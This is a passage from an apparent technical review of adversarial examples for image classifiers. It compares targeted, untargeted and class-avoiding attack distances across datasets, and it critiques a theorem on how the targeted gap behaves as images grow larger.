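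On ImageNet they are not, probably because of rounding. After rounding, the smallest possible L∞ change is one brightness step, 1/255 or about 0.0039, which is the 0.004 reported for the easiest class. If the boundary were ten times closer, the rounded result would be the same, so the true gap could be much wider than the factors of 1.5 and 2.5. Carlini and Wagner's averages of 0.006 and 0.01 are about 1.5 and 2.5 steps, so some images and targets need more than one step, although they write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to get any desired label.

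Rounding probably matters on CIFAR-10 too, where the easiest class is 2.3 steps away. The L∞ search was also imperfect there, since an older and simpler attack in the same comparison reached the easiest class at 0.0078 instead of 0.0092. Using the smaller distance raises the ratios to 1.7 and 2.4.

L0 is different because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much each pixel can reduce the margin. Once an attacker has changed the most influential pixel as far as it can go, they must move on to the next, which helps less. Suppose the best pixel reduces the margin by 1, the second best by 1/2, the third by 1/3 and so on. A margin of 2 then takes 4 pixels, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08, and a margin of 4 takes 31. Doubling the margin multiplies the number of pixels by almost eight in this example, whereas it only doubles the distance under L2 or L∞.

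This makes a very large L0 ratio on ImageNet plausible, but the exact figure of 108 is uncertain. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with every pixel in the set it may change, then removes pixels from that set one at a time. It never puts one back, so it can't correct a bad early removal, and hard targets may give it more chances to make one.

### Ten classes and a thousand

ImageNet also has more classes, and this widens the gap even if no class is any harder to reach. The smallest of 999 distances tends to be lower than the smallest of nine, and the largest tends to be higher. Suppose the distances from an image to its wrong classes are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2:

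| Wrong classes tried | Easiest | Random | Hardest | Random ÷ easiest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 999 | 0.35 | 1 | 1.65 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

Distances to different classes aren't independent, because an image that is close to one breed of dog is usually close to several. But a test by Chen and colleagues suggests that the number of target classes tried still has a large effect on the ratios. They attacked 100 ImageNet pictures with only nine target classes, and the average L2 distances were 0.511 for the easiest class, 0.705 for a random class and 0.969 for the hardest. The ratios to the easiest class are 1.4 and 1.9, the same as in their MNIST test, while Carlini and Wagner's were 3.0 and 6.9. Some of the difference must have another cause, since the average for a random class should not depend on how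 many classes the experimenter samples, and it was 0.705 in Chen and colleagues' test and 0.96 in Carlini and Wagner's.

A sample of 100 of the 999 classes has only a one-in-ten chance of including the nearest class, and the same chance of including the farthest, so sampling tends to understate the gap between them.

### Which classes are near

An average over random targets hides large differences between pairs of classes. Papernot and colleagues tried to turn each of 10,000 handwritten digits into all nine others by switching pixels to full brightness, two at a time, until the network gave the chosen answer or 14.5% of the image had changed. Across this set of digits and two similar ones, 97.1% of attempts succeeded, and the successful ones changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. The digits 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. It was easy to turn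 other digits into 0, 8 or 9, but very hard to turn them into 1 or 7.

Turning a 1 into an 8 is therefore much easier than the reverse, partly because this attack could only add ink and a 1 has less ink than an 8. Carlini and Wagner's network similarly labels an entirely black image (no ink) as a 1 and an entirely white one as an 8.

Distances can be asymmetric even without such a restriction on the attack. Suppose two classes meet at 0 on a line, with typical members of the first at −1 and of the second at 3. Moving a typical member of the first class to the boundary takes a change of 1, and moving one of the second takes 3. The distance depends on how deep inside its own region an image starts. Papernot and colleagues found some support for this when they tracked the network's probabilities during their attacks. Harder pairs needed more change to leave the source class, but about the same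 amount from there to reach the target.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks can darken pixels as well as brighten them. In their pictures of every pairing of source and target digit, turning a 7 into a 6 was the hardest case and one of the few where a person could see the L2 change. The pictures use only one example of each digit, so a different 7 might have been easier to turn into a 6.

Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, used the same L2 attack to measure the distance for each of the 90 pairs of digits. For each digit, they used the image whose distances were closest to the average of 100 images. On LeNet, a small standard network that they trained 100 times, the distances averaged 2.28 and ranged from 1.21 for the closest pair to 3.84 for the farthest, a factor of about 3.2.

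Hiding half of the input pixels at random during training raised the average to 2.63 and lowered the ratio to 2.5. A different training algorithm, RMSprop, lowered the average to 1.98 and raised the ratio to 4.8, mostly because the closest pair's distance fell from 1.21 to 0.70. By comparison, retraining the standard network typically shifted the closest distance by only about 0.1.

In photographs, the near classes are mostly the ones that look alike, such as cars and trucks. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained two five-class networks to resist attacks, one on cats and four other animals, the other on cats and four non-animal classes. Cats were the least robust class in the first network and the most robust in the second, with the same cat pictures. An image's untargeted distance therefore depends heavily on which other classes the network can assign. *Examining the Proximity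 of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) reports a related pattern inside networks, where an unaltered image's activations are already closer to those of the class an attack will reach than to those of other classes.

Some target classes are hard to reach from almost any input. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports success rates for five target classes on five CIFAR-100 networks. Attacks aimed at "bicycle" succeeded 85% to 96% of the time, but those aimed at "road" only 15% to 26%. The suggested explanation is that networks recognise some classes by colour or other coarse features, which small changes can't easily imitate. Road was the hardest of the five on every network, but the attacker built all the changes with the same separate model, CLIP, so the agreement may partly reflect the difficulty of making road-like changes with CLIP.

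### Does adversarial training narrow the gap?

Adversarial training moves the decision boundaries away from the training images. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein measured an average untargeted L2 distance of 0.21 for an ordinary network and 0.70 to 0.73 for two adversarially trained ones. The ratio of targeted to untargeted distance shrinks if training increases the distance to the nearest class by a larger factor than the distances to the others.

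The most direct evidence comes from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which compares several attacks on 1,000 test images per dataset, with and without a target class. The table gives the smallest median distance any attack achieved, first untargeted and then targeted, with the ratio in brackets.

| Network | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 7, 14 (2.0) | 1.41, 2.27 (1.6) | 0.134, 0.201 (1.5) |
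| MNIST, trained against L∞ attacks | 8, 20 (2.5) | 1.23, 1.89 (1.5) | 0.330, 0.355 (1.1) |
| MNIST, trained against L2 attacks | 15, 24 (1.6) | 2.50, 3.19 (1.3) | 0.226, 0.271 (1.2) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 8, 19 (2.4) | 0.61, 1.03 (1.7) | 0.032, 0.055 (1.7) |
| CIFAR-10, the same with extra data | 11, 32 (2.9) | 0.69, 1.21 (1.8) | 0.040, 0.063 (1.6) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 13, 25 (1.9) | 0.91, 1.38 (1.5) | 0.024, 0.037 (1.5) |

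On MNIST, training against L2 attacks narrowed the relative gap in all three norms. Training against L∞ attacks nearly closed it under L∞ but widened it under L0. The L∞-trained network may have little room for a gap under L∞, because its untargeted distance is already 0.33 and changing each value by at most 0.5 is enough to turn any image a uniform grey.

The comparison includes no ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but in the tests by Chen and colleagues and with DDN, such networks had an L2 ratio of about 1.9. The adversarially trained networks here had lower ratios, from 1.5 to 1.8, but a larger extra distance, 0.42 to 0.52 compared with 0.14 to 0.18. So on CIFAR-10, adversarial training seems to narrow the gap slightly as a ratio while roughly tripling it as a distance. This evidence is weaker than the MNIST result because the networks have different designs and the older figures are means,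 not medians.

The kind of attack used in training may affect how much farther a chosen class is. The usual method trains on changes that make the correct answer less likely, whatever replaces it, so it mostly increases the distance to the nearest classes. Chen and colleagues instead trained with added MNIST examples aimed at all nine wrong classes. The L2 distances to the easiest, a random and the hardest class then rose by 23%, 25% and 24%, leaving the ratios almost unchanged. Their training was also much lighter, with 9,000 altered images made from 1,000 originals, so the choice of targets may not fully explain the difference.

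Small changes in these ratios are hard to interpret. Defensive distillation, an older defence that trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, lowered the ratio of hardest to easiest on CIFAR-10 from 3.0 to 2.6 in Carlini and Wagner's test. In Chen and colleagues' test, raising the defence's strength setting from 1 to 100 increased the ratio from 2.6 to 3.2.

Recent work provides little evidence on how much farther a chosen class is. Like AutoAttack, the 2026 benchmark by Scionis and colleagues counts any wrong answer as a success, so it yields no targeted distances. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) reports that, on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, steering an attack towards one class made no significant difference to its success rate. For most images, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or never did. This result is about how to search for a wrong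 answer, so it doesn't show how far away a chosen one is.

*GSBA$^K$* (2025) tests both goals on robust ImageNet networks, but with a distance limit of 2 for untargeted attacks and 8 for targeted ones, so the success rates can't be compared directly. The larger limit reflects how much harder the experimenters expected the targeted goal to be. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured both distances in 2026 and found that the difference between them was smaller for larger images.

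## Whether the extra distance vanishes for large inputs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved a theorem that, once an input has enough values, targeting one class adds almost nothing, in relative terms, to the distance the input must move. They then attacked networks at four image sizes to see whether the gap shrinks in practice as images grow. Real images and networks probably don't meet the theorem's premises, and whether the measured gap shrinks depends on the unit.

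### Nearly every point is close to every large region

The theorem rests on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. Suppose we fill a picture with static by drawing each of its $n$ brightness values at random between 0 and 1. We call the picture bright if its average brightness is above 0.5, and dark otherwise. The average has a standard deviation of about $0.29/\sqrt{n}$ across pictures. The smallest change that lowers the average by $h$ is to subtract $h$ from every value, which has an L2 length of $h\sqrt{n}$. The two factors of $\sqrt{n}$ cancel, so about two thirds of bright pictures are within an L2 distance of 0.29 of a dark one, whether they have a thousand values or a million.

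Meanwhile, the cube of all possible pictures gets larger. Its diagonal is $\sqrt{n}$, which is 111 for 64 × 64 colour pictures and 693 for 400 × 400 ones. Relative to this diagonal, nearly every point is very close to the boundary.

Regions of other shapes behave similarly. If a region fills at least half of the cube, the share of the cube farther than $\varepsilon$ from it is at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$. This bound is 4.3% at a distance of 1 and less than four in a million at a distance of 2, for every $n$.

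Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to untargeted attacks. If the source class fills at most half of the cube, the wrong classes together fill at least half, so nearly every point is close to some wrong class. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, objected that such arguments can't explain targeted attacks, because only one other region is likely to lie just across the boundary from a given point. The 2026 theorem shows that this picture, though natural in two or three dimensions, fails in high dimensions if the regions are large enough.

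### The price of a smaller target

A single target class usually fills less than half of the cube, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues handle this case in two steps, assuming that the target's region has a volume of at least $V_0$.

1. Expand the region by a distance $\varepsilon_0$ chosen so that $e^{-\pi\varepsilon_0^2} = V_0$. The expanded region must fill at least half of the cube. Otherwise the points outside it would fill more than half, and nearly the whole cube would be within $\varepsilon_0$ of them. The target's region, which is farther away than that, would have to fit into what remains, and it is too large to fit.
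2. Expand by a further $\varepsilon$. The region now fills at least half of the cube before this second expansion, so the original bound applies, and at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ of the cube stays out of reach.

The guaranteed distance is therefore $\varepsilon$ for an untargeted attack and $\varepsilon + \varepsilon_0$ for a targeted one, where

$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}.$$

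The number of input values doesn't appear in this formula. With 15 equal regions, $V_0 = 1/15$ and the extra distance is 0.93. The extra distance grows very slowly as the target region shrinks, reaching only 2.1 for a region that fills a millionth of the cube.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state the result in terms of the MSE, $\gamma$. An untargeted MSE of $\gamma$ corresponds to an L2 distance of $\sqrt{n\gamma}$, which grows with $n$, while the extra 0.93 stays the same. The table shows this for an MSE of 0.0001 with 15 equal regions.

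| Colour image | Guaranteed untargeted L2 | Guaranteed targeted L2 | Ratio of MSEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.11 | 2.04 | 3.4 |
| 400 × 400 | 6.93 | 7.86 | 1.3 |

The ratio tends to 1 as $n$ grows. The paper's final formula counts the extra distance twice, so it is looser than the paper's derivation. It gives ratios of 7.2 and 1.6, but its ratio also tends to 1. A sharper inequality in the paper by Shafahi and colleagues would reduce the extra distance from 0.93 to 0.60.

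The bounds so far assume points are spread evenly over the cube, but images are not. The theorem accounts for this with $U_i$, the maximum density of class $i$, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. An image of class $i$ is within the guaranteed distance of the target with probability at least $1 - U_i e^{-\pi n\gamma}$.

The same reasoning should extend to class-avoiding attacks, although the theorem covers only single targets. The proof uses nothing about the target's region except its volume, so we can replace that region with all the acceptable regions combined. With 15 equal regions, an attacker who avoids the source and four other classes still accepts two thirds of the cube, and the bound adds no extra distance. If the attacker accepts only three classes, $V_0 = 1/5$ and the bound adds a distance of 0.72.

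### Two gaps between the theorem and its conclusion

The theorem compares two guaranteed distances, and the true minimal distances can be much shorter. The ratio of the true distances therefore need not tend to 1, even though the ratio of the guaranteed distances does. Consider a classifier that uses only the first input value and answers S below 1/3, P from 1/3 to 2/3, and R above 2/3. Each region fills a third of the cube for every $n$, and if the images of each class are spread evenly over its region, no density exceeds 3, so both premises of the theorem hold. Yet an image whose first value is 0.2 is 0.13 from P and 0.47 from R, so R is 3.5 times as far away as the nearest wrong class, however large the image.

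The other gap is that the theorem holds the MSE fixed while $n$ grows, so the guaranteed success rate rises towards 100%, whereas the experiments hold the success rate fixed at 90%. Suppose there are 15 classes, each spread evenly over its own fifteenth of the cube, so that $U_i = 15$. The bound then guarantees 90% success at an L2 distance of 1.26 for untargeted attacks and 2.19 for targeted ones, again for every $n$. The ratio of the MSEs is 3.0 at both 64 × 64 and 400 × 400. If densities stay bounded, the theorem gives no reason to expect the measured ratio to fall.

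### Do real images and networks meet the premises?

The guarantee is useful only if the density $U_i$ does not grow too quickly with $n$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this on their own images and found that it does grow too quickly. They drew the smallest box they could around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and computed the rate $\lambda$ at which the box's volume $e^{-\lambda n}$ shrinks. On all three of their datasets $\lambda$ rose with $n$, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially. For pictures of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 to 2.91 at 96 × 96.

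A class confined to a volume of $e^{-\lambda n}$ has a density of at least $e^{\lambda n}$ somewhere, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. For the food photographs at 64 × 64, $\lambda$ averaged 1.53, and the bound guarantees nothing until the L2 distance exceeds about 77. A change of at most 55 is enough to turn any picture of that size into a uniform grey.

The exact values of $\lambda$ are uncertain. A box in $n$ dimensions needs more than $n$ pictures, so the experimenters made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. The seed classes had only 300 originals each, which may make some directions look thinner than they are. But even at the largest MSE they report, about 0.004, the guarantee would apply only if $\lambda$ were more than a hundred times smaller.

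A robust classifier may also be possible when classes are tightly packed. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in an exponentially small volume. Such packing isn't enough by itself, because two classes could share the same small volume, but they also proved that it is enough when the classes are sufficiently separated.

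The theorem's other premise is that every decision region fills at least $V_0$ of the cube, with $V_0$ independent of $n$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend it by arguing that $m$ regions have an average volume of $1/m$, and that an accurate classifier must give each class a non-negligible share of the cube. But the smallest region can be much smaller than the average, and accuracy constrains a classifier only where there are real images, which occupy a vanishing part of the cube according to the paper's own measurements.

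Almost all of the cube looks like static, so the way a network classifies static gives a rough idea of the volume of each class's region. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports results for 1,000 noise images on networks that know ImageNet's 1,000 classes. VGG16 classified 98.9% of the images as a doormat, and BN-Inception classified 99.3% as chain mail. ResNet-50 spread its answers more widely, but still used only six classes. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) found that AlexNet and GoogLeNet labelled almost every photograph "bottle" when heavy noise was added. The noise in these tests differed somewhat from points drawn uniformly from the cube, and a sample of 1,000 can't distinguish a region that fills one ten-thousandth of the cube from an empty one. Still, the results make it unlikely that the regions are anywhere near equal in volume.

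Differences in region size matter fairly little, because an input has to move a distance of only 2.1 to reach even a region that fills a millionth of the cube. The premise fails badly only if a region's volume shrinks exponentially with $n$, which can easily happen. Suppose a class consists of all pictures with an average brightness above 0.6. The average for static gets closer to 0.5 as $n$ grows, so this region's share of the cube falls exponentially. To reach it from typical static, an attacker has to add about 0.1 to every value, which is an MSE of 0.01 at any image size.

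### The experiments at four image sizes

With both premises in doubt, the measurements have to stand on their own. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took three collections of large images and shrank them to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400:

- VegSeed has 4,500 pictures of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to tell which of ten generators made each one.

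They trained 16 models for each dataset and size, combining four architectures with four kinds of training or defence, and ran untargeted attacks on them all. They then took the most robust model at each size and attacked it with every class in turn as the target. The attack followed the gradient in small steps and stopped at the first success. The table gives the ratio of targeted to untargeted MSE at 90% success, first averaged over targets and then for the hardest target.

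| Dataset | Target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

On VegSeed and Food-30 the ratios are clearly lower at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64, though three of the four rise slightly between the last two sizes. On ResynthDB the ratios fall, then return to their starting values or higher. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuations, because the changes to the images are extremely small there. That is plausible because rounding could considerably alter the untargeted change at 400 × 400, which has a root-mean-square size of about half a brightness step.

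But the most robust ResynthDB model also changed with image size. It was an adversarially trained MobileNet at the two smallest sizes, an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256 × 256, and a CLIP-based classifier defended by JPEG compression at 400 × 400. The CLIP-based classifier shrinks every image to 224 × 224 before classifying it, so it doesn't use the full 400 × 400 resolution. Either the model or the image size could have caused the jump from 2.52 to 3.90.

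VegSeed has a milder version of this problem. EfficientNet was the most robust at 64 × 64 and ResNet-50 at the other sizes. For ResNet-50 alone, the untargeted MSE falls by a factor of 5.6 between the smallest and largest images, compared with 15 when the most robust model at each size is used. Food-30 is the best evidence for the authors' claim, because it is the only dataset with the same architecture and training throughout, and its average ratio falls at every step.

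The experimenters also tuned the two attacks unequally, optimising the step size for the untargeted attack but fixing it at 0.01 for the targeted one. If this left the targeted search with a larger error, the ratios are too high, by an amount that may vary with image size.

### A gap that shrinks in one unit and grows in another

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also report that the plain difference between the targeted and untargeted MSE fell consistently as image size increased. This is weak evidence that the extra distance vanishes. A 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 × 64 one, so if both L2 distances stayed the same, both MSEs and their difference would fall by a factor of 39. The measured difference fell by a factor of 35 on VegSeed, 18 on ResynthDB and 9 on Food-30.

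The table converts the MSEs to L2 distances and shows how much longer the targeted one was, on average over targets.

| Extra L2 distance | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Food-30 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 1.22 |

On Food-30, which gives the cleanest comparison, the extra distance nearly doubles as inputs get larger, and for the hardest target it grows from 2.6 to 5.7. In the theorem, the extra distance is measured in L2 and stays constant, at 1.04 for 30 equal regions. The measurements don't contradict the theorem, because it concerns guarantees and its premises don't hold, but they don't seem to reflect the mechanism it describes.

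On Food-30, the extra change per brightness value fell from about 4 steps to 1.2 on the 255-step scale. This figure is probably more relevant than the ratio of L2 distances to whether a person would notice the change. The L2 ratio also fell, from 1.9 to 1.6, but choosing the class still required moving the input much farther. At 400 × 400, the L2 ratio was between 1.5 and 2.0 on the three datasets, much the same as on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10.

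### Is the number of values responsible at all?

A larger version of a photograph contains more detail and more values, and either could make a network easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues separated the two by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which adds values but no detail. They proved that doubling the width and height this way exactly doubles the L2 distance at which adversarial examples become unavoidable for every classifier, so the MSE stays the same. Their argument should apply equally to a chosen target. If so, extra values alone don't change the ratio between the best achievable targeted and untargeted distances.

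When digits were enlarged, adversarially trained networks roughly followed this predicted scaling, but ordinary networks became much easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' weakness to their training. They also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 (3,072 values). Both have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 network was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their size.

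Distances to a chosen class can also vary widely when the input size stays the same. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the set of images that each of 18 CIFAR-10 networks assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. For the most robust networks, it extends in about 250, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The squared L2 distance from an image of random static to the set ranged from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. The squared distance between two random points in the cube of possible pixel values is typically 512.

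Salvatore and colleagues take this as evidence that the dimension of a class's region, which training can change, determines how close the region is to everything else. The correlation is strong, but their search didn't try to minimise the distance. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the contrast, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly.

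In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) measured concentration in the images themselves. They estimated that it would allow an imperfect CIFAR-10 classifier to keep more than 93% accuracy under L∞ changes of 8/255. One of the strongest networks in the comparison by Salvatore and colleagues keeps 71%. Concentration therefore can't explain most of the remaining weakness, at least for untargeted attacks.

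In Shamir and colleagues' account of targeted attacks, the number of classes matters more than the number of input values. A network with $m$ classes has $m$ logits, and an attacker who can freely adjust about $m$ pixels has enough independent controls to set every logit. In their test on MNIST, changing the same 11 pixels in different ways was enough to turn one digit into any other. Their analysis allows pixel values outside the valid range and applies only to L0, so it doesn't give an L2 distance.

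Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the trend they found. Training the same architecture on their 64 × 64 images, enlarged to 400 × 400 by duplicating pixels, would help settle this. If the ratio also fell for the enlarged images, the cause would have to be how networks learn from larger inputs, since the images would contain no new information.

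## Avoiding a whole set of classes

The measurements so far compare the two extremes, any wrong class and one chosen class. Many attackers want something in between, because the nearest wrong class is often almost right. For example, ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 130 breeds of dog. An untargeted attack on a photograph of a beagle succeeds if the network classifies it as a foxhound, but this result doesn't help someone who wants to hide the dog. A tester also learns little from it about whether the network could mistake the dog for a lorry.

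### How often the nearest wrong class is a near miss

*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) sorts the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 11 groups by meaning, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and devices. It then attacks ResNet-50 on 3,000 photographs, three per class, and counts how often each attack changes the predicted class and how often the new class is outside the original group.

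| Attack | Changed the class | Left the group |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, untargeted (repeated small gradient steps) | 100% | 40.5% |
| DeepFool, untargeted | 98.3% | 35.8% |
| SparseFool, untargeted (changes few pixels) | 99.0% | 39.0% |
| BIM aimed at the least likely class | 100% | 96.9% |

With these group sizes, a wrong class drawn at random would be outside the original group about 90% of the time, so the untargeted attacks land in neighbouring classes much more often than chance would predict. Even the successes in leaving the group overstate how far the attacks got from the original class, since Shamsabadi and colleagues trace many of them to confusion between devices and containers, which are separate groups.

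Dogs are the clearest example of how avoiding a set of classes can rule out the nearest wrong class. Of 390 dog photographs, DeepFool turned 352 into another breed, so at most 38 (about 10%) became something other than a dog. An attacker who must avoid all dogs loses 129 of the 999 wrong classes. If those 129 were chosen at random, the nearest wrong class would still be allowed 87% of the time. Because DeepFool moves toward what it estimates to be the nearest boundary, the nearest wrong class is probably still allowed for closer to 10% of dog photographs.

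The same pattern appears with smaller sets of classes. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) ran untargeted PGD at 8/255 on one ordinary and two adversarially trained networks per dataset. On CIFAR-10, 76% to 80% of the wrong answers stayed within the same broad group (vehicles or animals), compared with about 47% if wrong answers were random. On CIFAR-100, whose classes come in groups of five, 37% to 39% stayed within the group, compared with about 4% at random.

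Mistakes on unaltered images stayed in the group about as often, 77% to 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 34% to 36% on CIFAR-100. These percentages are shares of the errors, and an untargeted attack causes many more errors, so it also causes more errors between groups. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of clean images and 55% of attacked ones, and a fifth of the errors fall outside the group in both cases. Errors between groups then rise from 1% of images to 11%. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that an untargeted attack is no better than no attack for causing these errors.

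Ozbulak (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied altered images that fool a second network as well as the one they were made for. For 71% of them, the wrong class was already among the five ranked highest for the unaltered photograph.

### The distances Kwon and colleagues report

Kwon and colleagues' 2019 attack for the disguised tank minimises both the probability of the avoided classes and the size of the change. They report 100% success, with distortions of 1.325 on MNIST and 34.762 on CIFAR-10. We need the untargeted distance for the same networks and images to see how much distance avoidance adds.

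*Random Untargeted Adversarial Example on Deep Neural Network* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same group, describes an attack that picks a wrong class at random for each image and pushes the image towards it. Despite the name, this is a targeted attack with an average-case target, so it is not a substitute for a class-avoiding attack. The paper compares it with Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L2 attack.

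| Goal | Year | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 2018 | 1.40 | 27.41 |
| Class avoidance | 2019 | 1.325 | 34.762 |
| Random class | 2018 | 1.99 | 42.32 |

On CIFAR-10, as expected, avoiding a set of classes appears to require moving the input farther than an untargeted attack does, by 27%. On MNIST it appears to require moving the input 5% less, which is impossible for true minimal distances on the same network and images. The networks, the images or the quality of the search must therefore have differed, and any of these could also account for some or all of the 27%. Burkard and Lagesse found that just retraining a digit network typically shifted the closest distance by about 0.1, which is more than the 0.075 difference on MNIST.

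The 2018 paper's distances are probably on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, because it lists a maximum L2 distance of 177.4 on CIFAR-10, and a change to 3,072 values between 0 and 1 can't have an L2 length above $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. Dividing by 255 gives 0.11 for the untargeted attack and 0.17 for a random class, which is plausible beside Carlini and Wagner's 0.17 and 0.33. On either scale, the 2018 paper's distance for a random class was 1.4 times its untargeted distance on MNIST and 1.5 times on CIFAR-10.

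Drawing the class at random was meant to hide the original class. Untargeted changes to a handwritten 7 often make the classifier label it 9, so a defender who knows that the image has been altered can guess that it was a 7. Kwon and colleagues (2018) call this "pattern vulnerability". If all ten digits are equally common and the attacker chooses each wrong class equally often, the label rules out only one digit, and the defender's best guess is right one time in nine.

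Avoiding a fixed set of classes doesn't give this protection. If an attacker altering a 7 avoids 9, the classifier's answers will cluster on the next nearest digit. To remove the pattern, the attacker has to accept the average distance over all wrong classes instead of the smallest. That larger change was still hard to notice in a test with 30 people, who recognised the altered digits only 2.2% less often than the originals, and the altered CIFAR-10 pictures about as often as the unaltered ones.

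### Searching for a way out of the group

The simplest way to move an input out of a group of classes is to target each class outside the group in turn and stop at the first success. Ma and colleagues do this and call it a "worst-case" attack, meaning worst for the defender. It is closer to what Carlini and Wagner call the best case, because it only has to reach the easiest class outside the group.

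Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki compared this method with quicker ones in *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (2022). Each attack had to avoid every class in the source's group, within an L∞ budget of 8/255. They grouped classes by visual similarity, with five per group on CIFAR-100 and an average of 1.79 on ImageNet. The table shows how often the network's answer was still in the right group.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, adversarially trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
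|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 76.5% | 81.7% | 64.2% |
| Best untargeted | 26.5% | 43.1% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| Best single search away from the group | 0% | 26.3% | 0% | 21.7% |
| Every outside class in turn | 0% | 25.4% | 0% | 20.6% |

On the ordinary networks, every image could be moved to a class outside its group within the budget. The untargeted attack still left the prediction in the correct group for 26.5% of the CIFAR-100 images, because its loss rewards leaving the original class rather than the whole group. Once an image has moved from one kind of tree to another, that loss can keep pushing it away from the original tree without pushing it away from the new one.

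We therefore can't tell from these results how much farther the attacker had to move the input. The results do show that a tester who runs an untargeted attack and then counts errors between groups will overestimate how well the network resists such errors. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, the overestimate is about 17 percentage points. It is smaller on ImageNet, where most classes have few or no others in their group.

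Trying every outside class is slow but hardly necessary. Kumano and colleagues sorted the 95 outside classes by logit and tried only the top few on the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network:

| Classes tried | Answer still in the right group | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2% | 1 minute |
| 3 | 26.1% | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 25.7% | 7 minutes |
| 95 | 25.4% | 138 minutes |

The other option is a single search with a loss that covers the whole group. Kumano and colleagues tested 15 such losses. One is the set-based margin, which lowers only the highest-scoring avoided class at each step. Others add up a quantity over the group or use LogSumExp, a smooth version of the maximum that acts on every member but mostly on those with high scores. A LogSumExp loss worked best with a single step, while a sum-based loss worked best with many steps.

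Adding up the cross-entropies of the avoided classes sounds reasonable but works badly. Let the group $A$ have $|A|$ classes with probabilities $p_i$. The attacker tries to increase

$$-\sum_{i \in A} \ln p_i,$$

and the slope of this sum with respect to the logit of an avoided class $j$ is $|A|\,p_j - 1$. Suppose the group has five classes and the network gives the source class a probability of 0.9. The slope for the source is 5 × 0.9 − 1 = 3.5, which is positive, so the attack tries to raise the source's logit. By making the source even more certain, it can drive the other four probabilities towards zero and so increase their cross-entropies. Kumano and colleagues describe this as a conflict between the terms, each of which lowers one probability while raising the others.

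Adding the avoided classes' probabilities before taking the logarithm removes the conflict. The attacker then increases $-\ln \sum_{i \in A} p_i$, which has a negative slope with respect to each avoided class's logit. But the slope is close to zero when their total probability is close to 1, so the search may barely move at the start.

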